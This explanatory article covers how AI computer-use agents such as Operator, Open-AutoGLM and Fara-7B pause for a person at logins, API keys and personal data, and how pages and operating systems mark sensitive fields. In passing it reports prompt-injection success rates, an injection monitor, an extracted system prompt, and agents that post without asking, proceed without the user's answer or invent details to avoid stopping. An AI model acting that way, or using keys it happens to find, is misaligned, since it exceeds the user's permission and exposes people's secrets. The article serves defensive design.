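# Handing control to a person when an AI agent reaches passwords, keys or personal data on screen

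## How agents read screens and when they stop for a person

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen by clicking, scrolling and typing as a person would. People give these agents tasks on websites, such as ordering groceries or booking an appointment, and many of those tasks involve a login page. The agent has to read the screen to act, and everything it reads, including any password shown, goes into the model's input and, in most products, to the computers of the company that runs the model. One safeguard is the handoff, in which the agent pauses, a person acts, and the agent resumes. The period when the person controls the mouse and keyboard is called the takeover.

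Downloading an electricity bill is a good test case because it is an ordinary task. A customer asks an agent to get last month's bill from the supplier's website. Logging in requires a password, then a one-time code that the supplier sends to the customer's phone. Once logged in, the agent can see the customer's name and address, the amount due, a chart of when the household uses power, and perhaps the last digits of a bank account number.

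The products that could run this errand have changed quickly. On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, to Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). On 17 July 2025, it moved Operator's core functions into ChatGPT agent, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). ChatGPT agent has since been withdrawn too. The notice on its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, gives no withdrawal date and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which launched on 9 July 2026. For some weeks, Work did less than the product it replaced. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complained that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login. OpenAI fixed this on 25 August 2026 by adding sign-in to Work's cloud browser, which runs on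 the provider's remote computer rather than the user's device, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Users enter their password in a separate form that keeps it from the model.

### From screenshot to click and back

To read the screen, an agent's program captures a screenshot, the page's code, a list of interface elements, or a mixture of these, and sends it to the model along with the task. The model sends back a request for an action. The program carries it out and then captures the screen again.

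OpenAI's guide for developers gives the example of a model that has to search a page for the word "penguin". The model returns instructions to left-click at the point 405 across and 157 down, then type "penguin". The developer's program carries these out as real mouse and keyboard input, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes much the same loop. Anthropic's model, Claude, requests a click at certain coordinates and then a screenshot, and the developer's application runs both in order and returns the results.

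In a newer variant, the model writes a small script instead of a list of clicks. OpenAI recommends this for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. A script can hold many actions, so the agent can do a lot between one observation and the next.

For the electricity bill, the loop might take about a dozen rounds, covering the supplier's home page, the login page, the page for entering the code, the account overview, the list of bills and the download. At each round the program captures everything on the screen, because it has no way to pick out the part the task needs. If the account overview shows the balance, the address and the household's consumption next to the link to the bill, all of it goes to the model, though the task needs only the link.

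Limiting an agent's actions does little to keep on-screen data private, as one of OpenAI's samples shows. The sample opens a fictional parcel page and lets the model only take screenshots and click "Show pickup details". After the click, the page displays a locker number and a pickup code. The next screenshot, which goes to OpenAI, includes both, and the model repeats them in its answer. The sample is meant to do this, but a developer who relied on the same limits to protect the code would still send it to OpenAI.

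Most login pages show dots in place of a password's characters, but the dots don't keep the password from the model if the agent has to type it. Someone must first give the model the password, and the model's request to type it normally contains the characters in plain text. One-time codes and API keys (strings that let a program use an online service on its owner's account) often appear without dots. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with Operator, reports that when the agent had to copy an API key from the screen, it almost always read the characters from the image and typed them out, making mistakes, where a person would have used copy and paste. The key therefore passed through the model even when the task was only to copy it.

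A secret can also remain in the agent's input after the page showing it has closed. The model behind Operator used past screenshots as well as the current one, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), so a code that appears in the sixth screenshot can still be part of the input at the seventh. This may not matter much for a one-time code, which expires, but a password or an API key usually stays valid until someone changes it.

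An agent's screenshots can leave out a secret if the program pauses capture, the secret never appears on screen, or software covers part of the picture before it is sent. OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots but lets them choose how.

### Four safeguards that look alike

Several different safeguards look the same to the user because, in each case, the agent stops and asks the user for something. They differ in who takes the next step and in what the model can read.

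| Safeguard | Who performs the sensitive step | What the model receives | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The person | Nothing from the screen during the takeover, if the product stops capturing | Type the password and code, then return control |
| Confirmation | The agent, after approval | Everything on the screen, before and after | Read the proposal and approve or reject it |
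| Watch mode | The agent | Everything on the screen | Stay on the page and follow the work |
| Refusal | Nobody, unless the person does it separately | Whatever the screen showed before the agent declined | Do the task without the agent, or drop it |

At the supplier's login page, a takeover is the right safeguard. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over when a task needed a login or payment details, and promised that Operator would neither collect nor screenshot what the user typed in takeover mode. It made a similar promise for ChatGPT agent. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its products, and users can't easily check them.

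OpenAI built confirmations to guard against the agent's mistakes, and they don't hide information from the model. In an example from the system card, the user wants to email someone to request a password reset. Operator writes the email, shows it and asks whether to send it, but by then the model has already processed the recipient and the text. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks, it counted 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. If the customer had asked the agent to pay the bill as well as download it, a confirmation before the payment would give her a chance to spot a wrong amount, but it wouldn't keep her card number from the model.

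In watch mode, Operator worked on sites such as email services only while the user was present, and paused when the user became inactive or moved to another page. OpenAI said that mistakes were more serious on these sites and that the agent might share sensitive information by accident. The user was there to catch bad actions. The model still received screenshots, including those of the inbox, so watch mode didn't provide the privacy users might expect from a feature that came on at sites they considered private.

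When an agent refuses a task, or the risky part of it, no person takes over. At launch, for instance, Operator refused to carry out banking transactions or make decisions on job applications. It would not have refused to download a bill, but it probably would have refused to log in to the bank and transfer the money. A refusal can come after the agent has already opened some pages, and it does not erase what the agent saw there.

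OpenAI has not consistently distinguished takeover from confirmation either. On the day Operator launched, one announcement described the agent asking the user to take over for logins, while the other described the model seeking "user confirmation" before entering login details. In the first case, the user types the password and the model never receives it. The second, read literally, means that the model types the password once the user approves.

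Which safeguard applies to a given step also varies by product and changes over time. Operator handed control to the user for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Under OpenAI's rules for developers as of November 2026, a CAPTCHA needs only the user's confirmation, and permission in the original request can be enough for logging in to a site the user asked to visit.

An agent that asks the user a question does not always wait for the answer. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, ChatGPT Agent could in some cases proceed on its own if the user did not answer.

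### What a takeover can and cannot cover

OpenAI's rules for developers put all sensitive data in one list, which includes passwords, one-time codes, API keys, medical and HR information, browsing history, financial details, precise location, and photos or files about a person. The list is a reasonable guide to what needs care, but it is too coarse for deciding when a person should take the controls, because the items differ in how an agent has to work with them.

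A secret is information that grants access by itself, such as the password to the electricity account or the code on the customer's phone. A takeover suits both very well, mainly because the agent needs only the page behind the login. They also come up at a predictable point and take half a minute to type. Once the customer has signed in, the website keeps a session, a signed-in state usually maintained with a cookie, so nobody has to enter the password again. The agent can then finish the job without the password ever having been in its input. A takeover works less well when the website displays the secret, as when a settings page shows a newly created API key, because it has to begin before the key appears and last until the key is off the screen.

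The customer's own personal data is a harder case because the agent often needs it for the task. If she also wants to know whether she paid more than last month, the model has to read both amounts. Her name and address are likely to be on every page of the account, so a takeover that kept them from the model would have to last from login to logout, and she would have to download the bill herself. The sensible choice for her to make is whether to let an agent into this account at all.

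The person using an agent may have no right to decide whether to share confidential information about other people or an employer. A property manager who has an agent collect the bills for twenty flats is sending the tenants' names and consumption to an AI company. An office worker who has an agent collect her employer's bills may be sending the rate the employer negotiated with the supplier. Taking over from the agent would not settle whether the tenants or the employer agreed to share this information. There may also be nothing to prompt a takeover, because a page of tenants' bills has no password box and looks like any other page of bills. Limiting which sites an agent may open and covering parts of the screenshot seem to be better tools here.

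A handoff can be meant to keep a secret from the model, or to leave a sensitive act to a person whether or not any secret is on the screen. OpenAI's rules for developers require a handoff before bypassing a browser warning that a site's connection is unsafe. The warning contains no secret, but OpenAI wants a person to make the decision. The same rules require a handoff for the final step of changing a password, where both aims plausibly apply.

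In practice, a system can also meet one aim without the other. A password manager that fills in the login form could meet the first aim by keeping the password from the model, even with nobody at the controls. A person who clicks "pay" herself meets the second aim, but if the program keeps taking screenshots, they may show her card number.

### Whose computer the browser runs on

How often an agent has to stop for a person depends a good deal on where its browser runs. A cloud browser starts out signed in to nothing. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the one in ChatGPT Work keeps its own cookies and sessions and has no access to the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins in the user's own browser. If a customer sends the agent to her electricity supplier's website, the site will therefore ask for her password and a code, and the agent will pause. Because the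 task continues after she closes her laptop, she may have only her phone with her when that happens. Once she has signed in, the session can stay open for later tasks, and it is kept on a computer at OpenAI, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* pointed out.

An agent on the user's own device may already be signed in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's Atlas was a desktop web browser with an agent mode. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reports that the launch demonstration in October 2025 showed a "take control" button and a red "stop" button, and that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said of the agent's work, "You can watch it or you don't have to". The blogger Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's help page, which said that agent mode could not access saved passwords, autofill data or other apps on the computer, and that users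 could run the agent logged out. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's desktop app has taken over part of its role and has wider access, since Work on the desktop can use local files and other desktop apps if the user permits it.

Taking control is simpler when the agent runs on the user's own machine, because the mouse is already at hand. But if the customer signed in to her electricity account last week and the session is still valid, no login page appears, so the agent doesn't stop for a password and goes straight to the account overview. The screenshot contains the same address and bank digits as it would in the cloud, and it is generally sent to the same place, because a local browser can still rely on a remote model. OpenAI's developer kit, for example, can drive a browser on the developer's own computer, but it still sends the page text or screenshots to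 OpenAI.

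## How an agent is made to stop and ask

An agent keeps taking screenshots and acting, even on a login page, until something interrupts it. Developers can get the model to stop by writing an instruction, by giving it an action that asks a person to take over, or by training it on examples of stopping. They can also put a rule in the program around the model, so that the agent pauses regardless of the model's output.

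### Telling the model to stop

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. OpenAI did not publish Operator's system prompt, but Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, credited security researcher Johann Rehberger with obtaining a copy within three days of the launch. A reposted version, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, is dated 24 January 2025. Extracted prompts can have gaps or errors, so the wording may not be exact.

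In its prompt, OpenAI told the model not to ask for credentials or payment methods unless it really needed them and, when it did, to "prompt the user to enter them using takeover mode". The model also had to leave CAPTCHAs to the user. It had to get confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

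At the electricity supplier's login page, the model has to recognize that the form requires credentials, that the task can't continue without them, and that the takeover line applies. It then has to ask the user to take over. The prompt lists the functions the model could call, including clicking, typing, waiting and reading the clipboard, but none of them starts a takeover. The request was presumably an ordinary chat message, with OpenAI's interface supplying the controls.

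Willison was amused that OpenAI kept Operator from solving CAPTCHAs by telling it not to. An instruction like this leaves the ability in place, and the model may not follow it. OpenAI tested a related problem using 31 prompt injections, planted text that an agent mistakes for instructions, all of which had worked on some earlier version of the model. The model was susceptible to 62% of them with no protection, 47% with instructions alone, and 23% in its final form. These tests measured resistance to hostile text, not readiness to hand over a login page, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but they are a reason to doubt a safeguard that consists only of a few lines in a prompt. OpenAI had also trained Operator to request takeovers, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt added.

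Developers can change instructions in minutes, and can add them even to another company's model that they cannot retrain.

### Giving the model a takeover action

Open-AutoGLM, an open-source program from the Chinese AI company Z.ai, operates phone apps and can request a takeover in the same way it performs any other action. The company's documentation page, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, lists ten actions, most of them similar to Tap, Type and Swipe. The last, Take_over, requests a manual takeover for a login or a CAPTCHA.

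Suppose the customer wants to get her bill from the supplier's phone app using Open-AutoGLM, which runs on her computer and controls the phone through a debugging connection. lanbaoshen's *Deep Dive into Open-AutoGLM Workflow* traces a single step through the source code. The program takes a screenshot, identifies the open app, and sends both to the model. The model replies with a short analysis and one line of code-like text. The function `parse_action` turns that line into a named action, and `ActionHandler.execute` carries it out. The program then deletes the image from the running record, keeps the model's reply, and starts the next step.

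A Take_over action comes with a message for the user, and a developer can supply a function that decides what happens next. The project's README, *Open-AutoGLM*, includes a sample that prints "Please complete manually:" and the message, then waits for the user to press Enter. Because the program handles one step at a time, it should take no screenshots while it waits. The customer types her password and code on the phone, then presses Enter on the computer, and the next step begins with a new screenshot.

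The README has a similar sample for confirmations, which prompts for a yes or no and returns the answer to the program. The takeover function returns nothing, so the program detects only that somebody pressed Enter, and the model has to determine from the next screenshot whether the login worked.

With a named action, the developer's program can stop taking screenshots, send a notification or record the time as soon as the action arrives. If the request is in a chat message, a person or other software has to interpret it first. The developer still has to build some of this handling. The sample needs a terminal window to wait in, and the README warns that interactive mode fails with an error if there isn't one. An agent running on a server would need another way to reach its user.

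If `parse_action` can't parse the model's reply, the program treats the task as finished. A garbled request for a takeover would therefore end the run without anyone asking the customer to log in, which is annoying but exposes nothing further.

According to the project's README, the agent requests a takeover when a screenshot is black, which usually means that the app is showing a payment, password or banking page. The phone blocks the program from capturing that screen, so the model doesn't receive its contents. The black screenshot is the project's one trigger that does not depend on the model recognising a login page.

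### Training the model to stop

Microsoft trained the pause into Fara-7B, a computer-use agent from November 2025 that is small enough to run on a user's own device. It learned from 145,603 recorded runs on websites, which other AI models had produced. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, call the moments at which a run has to stop critical points. They define a critical point as a binding transaction or agreement that would require the user's permission to do one of the following:

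- use personal or sensitive information, such as login credentials, an address or payment details, to complete a transaction;
- send something that people would expect to come from a person, such as an email or a job application;
- take a step that is difficult to reverse.

If the task is to book a flight, the critical point comes after the agent finds the flight and before it buys anything. Read strictly, the definition fits the electricity account poorly, since downloading a bill is hardly a transaction. But Awadallah and colleagues name logging in as a critical point elsewhere in the paper, and one of their training examples stops at a sign-in page.

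Microsoft did most of the work on stopping when it produced the training runs. One model, WebSurfer, clicked and typed, while another, Orchestrator, planned the task and checked each step. After every action, Orchestrator filled in a five-field ledger using the full list of past actions and the last two screenshots. The right-hand column shows what the ledger might contain when a run reaches the supplier's login page.

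| Field | What Orchestrator records | At the login page |
|---|---|---|
| `is_at_critical_point` | Whether the agent is about to give away sensitive or personal information or do something irreversible | Yes |
| `is_satisfied` | Whether the task is complete | No |
| `last_action_successful` | Whether the last action had the intended effect | Yes, the click on "Log in" opened the form |
| `is_in_loop` | Whether WebSurfer is repeating itself without progress | No |
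| `next_steps` | What WebSurfer should do next, in ordinary language | Stop, because the user has to log in |

A "yes" in the first field overrode every other signal. At other points in a run, Orchestrator could send WebSurfer back to work if WebSurfer declared the task finished too early. At a critical point, WebSurfer had to stop, even if the task was incomplete and its own output was to continue.

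At that moment, Microsoft disabled every action except stopping, rather than having the program end the run. WebSurfer therefore had to write why it could not continue, just as it wrote a short explanation before each click. Microsoft then trained Fara-7B on these explanations as well as the actions. Awadallah and colleagues say that this helps the model stop in situations it did not meet in training. That is plausible, but testing it properly would require a second model trained on stops without explanations.

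In one example, the agent's task is to buy GitHub Copilot, a subscription for programmers. The agent opens the product page, clicks through to the plans, notes that the Pro plan costs $10 a month or $100 a year, and clicks the button for a free trial. GitHub then asks for a sign-in. The agent explains that the user has to enter credentials before it can go on, and stops.

A model trained only on runs like this would learn how to stop but learn little about how to resume. Microsoft therefore added a third model to simulate the user. At a critical point, this simulated user could approve the step or supply personal information, and the run continued. It could also set a follow-up task once the first was done. Only a small fraction of the training runs included a simulated user.

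### What Fara-7B did not learn

Microsoft never let a run cross a critical point without approval, so Fara-7B's training examples show what comes after one only where the simulated user had stepped in. Awadallah and colleagues warn that the model may not behave as expected after a critical point. Most of the electricity bill task happens at that stage. After the customer logs in and gives control back, the agent has to navigate a kind of account page that it rarely saw in training.

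Microsoft later built replicas of six kinds of site that normally require a login, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, and tested its agents on them (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Fara-1.5*). Fara-7B completed 18.8% of the tasks on average, and Fara1.5-9B, its successor of similar size, completed 71.8%. The comparison favours the newer model, which had trained on other tasks in the same replicas, but 18.8% is low for an agent that is supposed to carry on after the user signs in.

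The choice of tasks was another limit. For about 28% of the training tasks, Microsoft started from websites it had selected by category, such as shopping or travel, and kept only tasks that an agent could finish without logging in. It had practical reasons for filtering, since up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible to complete or check before it applied this and its other criteria. Most of the remaining tasks came from an agent exploring random websites, and the paper does not state the same rule for those. Fara-7B encountered some sign-in pages, as the GitHub run shows, but its training included few tasks in which a login is an expected step partway through.

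Microsoft tested whether Fara-7B stops when it should by writing 23 tasks for replica websites, such as buying a gift from an online shop. The model stopped before the critical point in 19 of them. In two of the other four it marked an email as read, which hardly matters, and in another it liked a post that the user had asked it to like. In the last, more serious failure, it published a post without asking. Awadallah and colleagues acknowledge that the test is small. None of the four failures involved a password, so the result is better evidence about irreversible actions than about secrets.

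### Asking and then carrying on

Fara1.5, which Microsoft described in June 2026, has an action called `ask_user_question` that pauses the run, whereas Fara-7B could hand back control only by ending its task. Microsoft also trained Fara1.5 to complete an irreversible step once the user has approved it.

Microsoft sorted the training tasks by three yes-or-no questions: whether the user had given permission for the irreversible step, whether the request included all the task details, and whether it included all the personal information. Each of the eight combinations had its own expected behaviour. If a user asks the agent to register her for a workshop and gives her name, email address and phone number, the agent should fill in every page and then ask before submitting. If she has also told it to submit, it should submit without asking. If she gives permission but leaves out her phone number,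 it should ask for the number, type it in and submit. Microsoft discarded any training run that crossed a critical point without approval.

This works well for a phone number, but a customer who answered with her password would be giving it to the model. Microsoft's examples cover names, email addresses and phone numbers, but not passwords. Microsoft Research's model card, *Fara1.5 27B*, lists sign-ins among the points where the model should stop and ask. The application around the model determines whether the customer then types her password into the browser herself or into the chat, so a developer who wants her to take control of the browser has to build that feature.

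Live logins also remained hard to include in training. *Fara1.5*, an announcement by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues updated in July 2026, gives the example of applying for an internship, which would need a real account and would send a real application. On live websites, a separate model checked each of the agent's questions before the simulated user could answer it. If the question concerned a real login, a checkout or a message, the program stopped and discarded the run. Microsoft built the replicas to compensate for this, and runs on them make up 12.8% of the final training material.

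Microsoft repeated its earlier critical-point test on Fara1.5 and reports that all three sizes of the model stop at a rate "in line with Fara-7B", but it gives no figure. If the test still used the same 23 tasks, one or two more misses would be too few to distinguish a real decline from chance.

Benchmarks and users also put some pressure on agents not to stop. WebTailBench, Microsoft's benchmark for web agents, originally marked an agent down for stopping at a page of customer details, even when it could have continued only by inventing a name and address. A developer who trained an agent against that scoring would have rewarded it for making things up. Microsoft has since changed the scoring so that stopping there counts as success. Users also want fewer interruptions, and Microsoft's presentation of Fara1.5 promises smoother logins and "recalibrated critical points" that do not block routine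 work. Fewer needless questions are welcome, but the same adjustment could remove a few necessary ones.

### Rules outside the model

The program that runs an agent can also pause it without input from the model. The simplest rule is a list of sites. The program generally has the address of the current page and can check it against the list before taking a screenshot. Depending on the list, it can block the site, require the user to be present, or hand over control.

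Operator had rules of this kind. OpenAI blocked sites that could enable activities its policies prohibit. The extracted prompt instructed the model to inform the user and stop trying if a page displayed "Site Unavailable", which may be how blocked sites appeared to the model. Watch mode's automatic pause also depended on the site and did not involve the model. The user could resume the task when she came back. But the program could detect only activity, so it might not pause for a user who was barely supervising, such as one who moved the mouse now and then while reading something else.

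No list can include every site that holds private information. A list will include a large bank but probably not a regional electricity supplier. A classifier, a model that sorts web addresses into categories, can cover sites that nobody has entered by hand. Microsoft used classifiers to choose training tasks for Fara-7B, sorting public addresses into groups such as shopping, entertainment and forums. A safety rule could use the same technique to find banks, clinics and utilities, though it would misclassify some sites. Even a correct category applies to the whole site, so the rule would pause the agent on the supplier's page about office hours as well as on the login form, unless it also checked for something more specific, such as a password field.

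Some rules need a model to apply them, even though they look like rules the program could enforce. Under OpenAI's rules for developers, for instance, only the user may take the final step of changing a password. A program can match an address exactly, but recognizing that final step requires interpreting the page, and websites present the step in many different ways.

A second model can do this kind of checking. Operator had one that examined each screen for prompt injections and paused the agent if it found a likely one. In OpenAI's tests, it caught all but one of 77 attempts, and the one it missed was borderline. It also raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. At that rate, it would needlessly interrupt about one in 25 errands that each took a dozen screens. After one round of testing turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share caught from 79% to 99% in a day, far faster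 than retraining an agent. A similar monitor could look for login forms and keys, but OpenAI's figures are for injections and don't show how well that would work.

Users can write rules as well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) arranges permission systems by how much control the user has. They range from systems in which an AI model predicts from the request what the user would allow to systems that enforce exactly what the user wrote. Only the second kind is fully independent of a model's judgement, but the user has to think of cases like the electricity supplier before the agent reaches them. Systems that predict permissions can fail in much the same way as an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority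 when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

### Keys the agent finds by chance

Most of these rules concern secrets that the agent needs, but an agent can also come across secrets it does not need. If the customer asks it to find the electricity bill in her email, it might open a message from her brother containing the password to his streaming account. If an office worker sends an agent to a settings page to change a notification address, the page might also display an API key.

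Neither Operator's instructions nor Fara-7B's definition of a critical point covers well the case where an agent comes across passwords, keys or personal data on a page it is reading. The lines in Operator's extracted prompt are about asking for credentials, which the agent has not done here. The prompt even permitted the model to transcribe sensitive details from images, such as identity documents and credit cards. Fara-7B's definition applies when the agent is about to use or reveal personal information, but here it has only read the page.

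A rule for secrets the agent finds has to forbid copying them, even into the agent's own notes. Fara-7B, for example, keeps only the three most recent screenshots but all of its earlier thoughts and actions. A key that appears only in a screenshot drops out of the model's input after a few steps. If the model writes the key into a thought, or saves it with the action for remembering facts, the key stays in the input until the end of the run.

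The rule also has to forbid using the secret, even when that would help with the task. An agent that lacks access to a page and has just read a working key could use the key to get in. But the customer's permission to search her email does not extend to her brother's account, and she could not have given that permission anyway. In January 2025 agents were often too clumsy for this to matter much, though Operator's developers could hardly rely on that to last. When OpenAI tested whether the model behind Operator could find an API key among a computer's files, it failed every time, while the text-based GPT-4o succeeded in 32% of attempts.

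Finally, the agent should tell the user that it has seen the key. The key was in a screenshot, so it may have reached the company that runs the model, and the user may want to replace it. The message should say where the key appeared, for example "the settings page displays an API key", but leave out the key itself, because repeating it would put another copy in the chat history.

The rule needs an exception for a user who wants the agent to move a key, say from a service's settings page into another program. The user's permission should name the key and its destination. A general request to "get the integration working" is too vague, because an agent could take it as permission to use any key it finds.

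### If the model fails to notice

Suppose the electricity supplier's login page, headed "View your documents", asks for a customer number and an "access phrase", and the model mistakes it for an ordinary form. With an instruction like Operator's, the model then doesn't apply the line about credentials. It doesn't have the access phrase, so it may well ask for it in the chat, and a customer who answers has given the model her password. In Open-AutoGLM, the model doesn't choose Take_over, so the function that waits for the customer never runs and the program keeps taking screenshots. It would pause only if the app blocked screenshots.

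Training should make such a mistake less likely, but it provides no second check when one happens. While Microsoft was producing the training runs, Orchestrator examined every step and could overrule WebSurfer. Fara-7B learned from those checks, but it runs without Orchestrator, so nothing repeats them when it works for a real user. In line with this, Microsoft advises users of Fara-7B to keep a person watching, restrict which sites the agent can open and not share passwords with it. Microsoft Research also warns against giving the largest Fara1.5 model unrestricted browser access on a machine with anything sensitive on it.

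If the supplier is on the list, a site rule would pause the agent at the odd login page just as it would at a normal one. Otherwise, the customer is relying on the model again. Using both safeguards should leave fewer gaps than using either alone, because they fail for different reasons. The model can miss a page that looks unusual, and the list doesn't cover a site that nobody has added.

Even a model that notices every secret is too late when the page displays one, such as a new API key, because it has to receive the screenshot before it can recognise the key. The program can stop capture in time only if someone knew in advance that the page would show a secret and set the program to stop.

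## The signals that mark a password, a key or personal data

The program that runs an agent can hold back a screenshot only if it can detect that the screen is sensitive. Some signals are in the code of the page or app, and others are in the text on the screen. Much personal data has neither, so a person or a program has to judge it from context.

### What a page or app declares

A web form that asks for a password normally uses an input field of type `password`. Under WHATWG's *The input element*, part of the standard for web pages, browsers should obscure what the user types there so that other people cannot see it. A program that controls the browser can look for such a field without taking a screenshot, whatever the page's wording. A model might not recognise the "access phrase" on the electricity supplier's login page as a password, but the field is probably still of type `password`.

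The dots hide the password only from someone looking at the screen. According to MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a guide for web developers, the field's value is still the text the user typed. An agent that is given the contents of form fields could therefore receive the password while the screen shows only dots. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that page code can also hold sensitive data that never appears on the visible page, so the user cannot tell from the screen what an agent receives.

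A "show password" button usually changes the field's type from `password` to `text`, so the browser shows the typed value as ordinary text. A program that looks for password fields then misses it, just as the password becomes readable. A password can also become readable while its field keeps the `password` type. According to MDN, some browsers have their own control for showing the characters, and a draft styling rule does something similar. In Apple's *Test that input-security*, a check for browser makers, the rule shows a field's contents as plain text while its type stays `password`. A careful program would remember every field that has ever had the password type and assume that any filled one may be legible.

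Sites can also label fields so that browsers and password managers can fill them in. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure* lists the labels, including `current-password`, `new-password`, `one-time-code`, `cc-number` for a card number and `cc-csc` for the card's security code. Sites can put these labels on plain text fields, so an agent can use them to recognize a one-time code field that it could not identify from the field's type alone. But labels are optional, and the label `off` is ambiguous. It can mean that the data is particularly sensitive (WHATWG's example is the activation code for a nuclear weapon), that nobody will use the value again, or that the site makes its own suggestions, so a bank's code field and a search box could both carry it.

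A correct label is not always enough. In *Developer documentation for TOTP codes missing* (2023), one developer reports that one password manager, 1Password, recognised a field labelled `one-time-code` in Firefox, but did not recognise it in Chrome until the developer added a hint that the field takes numbers. Where labels are missing, software has to guess from the field's name, and WHATWG gives several reasons why these guesses go wrong: "name" can mean a surname or a username, clues differ between languages, and some developers have to use names unrelated to the contents. Android apps have similar labels, but the system passes them on without checking them, according to Android Developers' *Optimize your app for autofill*.

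Desktop programs have no page code, but most report their buttons and fields to an accessibility interface, which screen readers and many agents read. The entry for a password field can identify it as one. Mozilla's *Accessibility/XForms:PasswordField*, which documents an older kind of web form, specifies a password role, a "protected" state and a value that can't be read. These signals are reliable only if the software reports the field correctly. WebKit Bugzilla (2009) describes a browser engine that reported a password field as an ordinary text entry, so a screen reader set to announce keystrokes would have read the password aloud. An agent relying on the same entry would not have known that the field was for a password.

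Custom-drawn password fields are harder to detect. A developer may build one from an ordinary text field and add the dots with a script. ARIA, the set of labels developers use to describe custom controls to screen readers, has no role for a password field, as BFIT-Bund, Germany's federal monitoring body for digital accessibility, explains. The only standard way to declare one is therefore to use HTML's own password field. In a discussion of whether to add such a role, quoted in Schwerdtfeger's *Re: Objection to password role* (2016), Fred Esch of IBM described a password box on a real checkout page that was an ordinary text field underneath. Another participant asked whether it changed back to the password type when the user hid the characters. Even if it did, a detector that checked the page when Esch did would have found no password field.

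### Flags that block the picture

Operating systems let an app keep its windows out of screenshots. On Android, an app can set `FLAG_SECURE` on a window, and a screenshot taken in the background comes out blank, according to Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities*. Open-AutoGLM treats such a black image as a reason to call the user. For an agent that relies on screenshots, the flag has an advantage over a field type or label, because the system withholds the contents even if the agent's developer did not plan for passwords.

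The flag's coverage has had gaps, though. CommonsWare's *PSA* (2016) found that drop-down lists, some menus and short pop-up messages did not inherit the flag from their window, so they appeared in screenshots. Behaviour also varies by Android version, so an agent tested on one phone may see more on another. In the remote phone-testing product described in Micro Focus' *Android secure layout*, protected screens appear in full on Android 8 to 11, a message replaces them on 12 and 13, and only the protected parts disappear from version 14 onwards.

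Blocking screenshots does not necessarily block access to the list of interface elements. Google has a separate flag, `accessibilityDataSensitive`, to protect those elements. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) recommends it for login pages, payment screens and anything else that shows personal or financial data. The flag hides an element from any app that has accessibility permission but has not declared itself an accessibility tool, and Google Play rejects apps that declare this falsely. Google aimed the flag at malware, but a general-purpose AI agent presumably wouldn't qualify as an accessibility tool either, so the flag would hide the element from it too. Manuel and Clifford present the flag as new in Android 16, although Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property* dates the underlying setting to API level 34, which is from an earlier version of Android.

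Android can also infer that an element is sensitive from labels for usernames, passwords and card details, as its source code shows in a version that e Foundation publishes. The system may then hide the element from screen sharing and recording, according to Microsoft's *View.ContentSensitivity Property*. Flutter's *Protect your app's sensitive content*, written for developers who use Google's Flutter toolkit, warns that a single sensitive element obscures the whole screen during capture. If the supplier's app marked the customer's bank digits as sensitive, the agent would also lose the link to the bill.

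Windows has a comparable setting that makes a window appear black in screenshots. An engineer writing on his Microsoft blog (2013) called it "just an obstacle, not a security measure", useful mainly against accidental disclosure. That is most of what an agent's user has to worry about, so even a weak barrier may help. But the app has to turn the setting on, so its absence doesn't show that a window is free of sensitive data.

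### What the characters reveal

Field types and labels mostly describe places where a user enters something, so when a page displays a secret, such as a new API key on a settings page, the program has to examine the text itself.

Some companies make their keys easy to recognize by starting them with a fixed prefix. GitHub's personal access tokens begin with `ghp_`, and Stripe's live secret keys with `sk_live_`. A program that searches for such a prefix followed by the right number of characters will raise few false alarms, apart from sample keys in documentation, but it will miss keys from any service not on its list. It can also find a key's ID and miss the secret key itself. Many access key IDs at Amazon Web Services begin with `AKIA`, but the secret key that goes with the ID has no prefix. The program should therefore hold back the whole screen when it finds a match.

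Card numbers have a built-in check, the Luhn checksum, which exists to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, double every second digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. WHATWG uses 4114360123456785 as its sample card number:

| Step | Digits | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Digits to double | 4, 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | |
| After doubling, less 9 where needed | 8, 2, 6, 0, 4, 8, 3, 7 | 38 |
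| Remaining digits | 1, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7, 5 | 32 |
| Total | | 70 |

Seventy is a multiple of 10, so the number passes. A tenth of all sixteen-digit numbers also pass, because exactly one final digit works for any first fifteen. If the supplier gives every payment a random sixteen-digit reference, a page with twenty payments will produce about two false alarms. The check can also miss a real card. If the program reads the number from an image and mistakes the final 5 for a 6, the total is 71 and the number fails. The checksum also can't verify the last four digits of a card on their own, which are often all that an account page shows.

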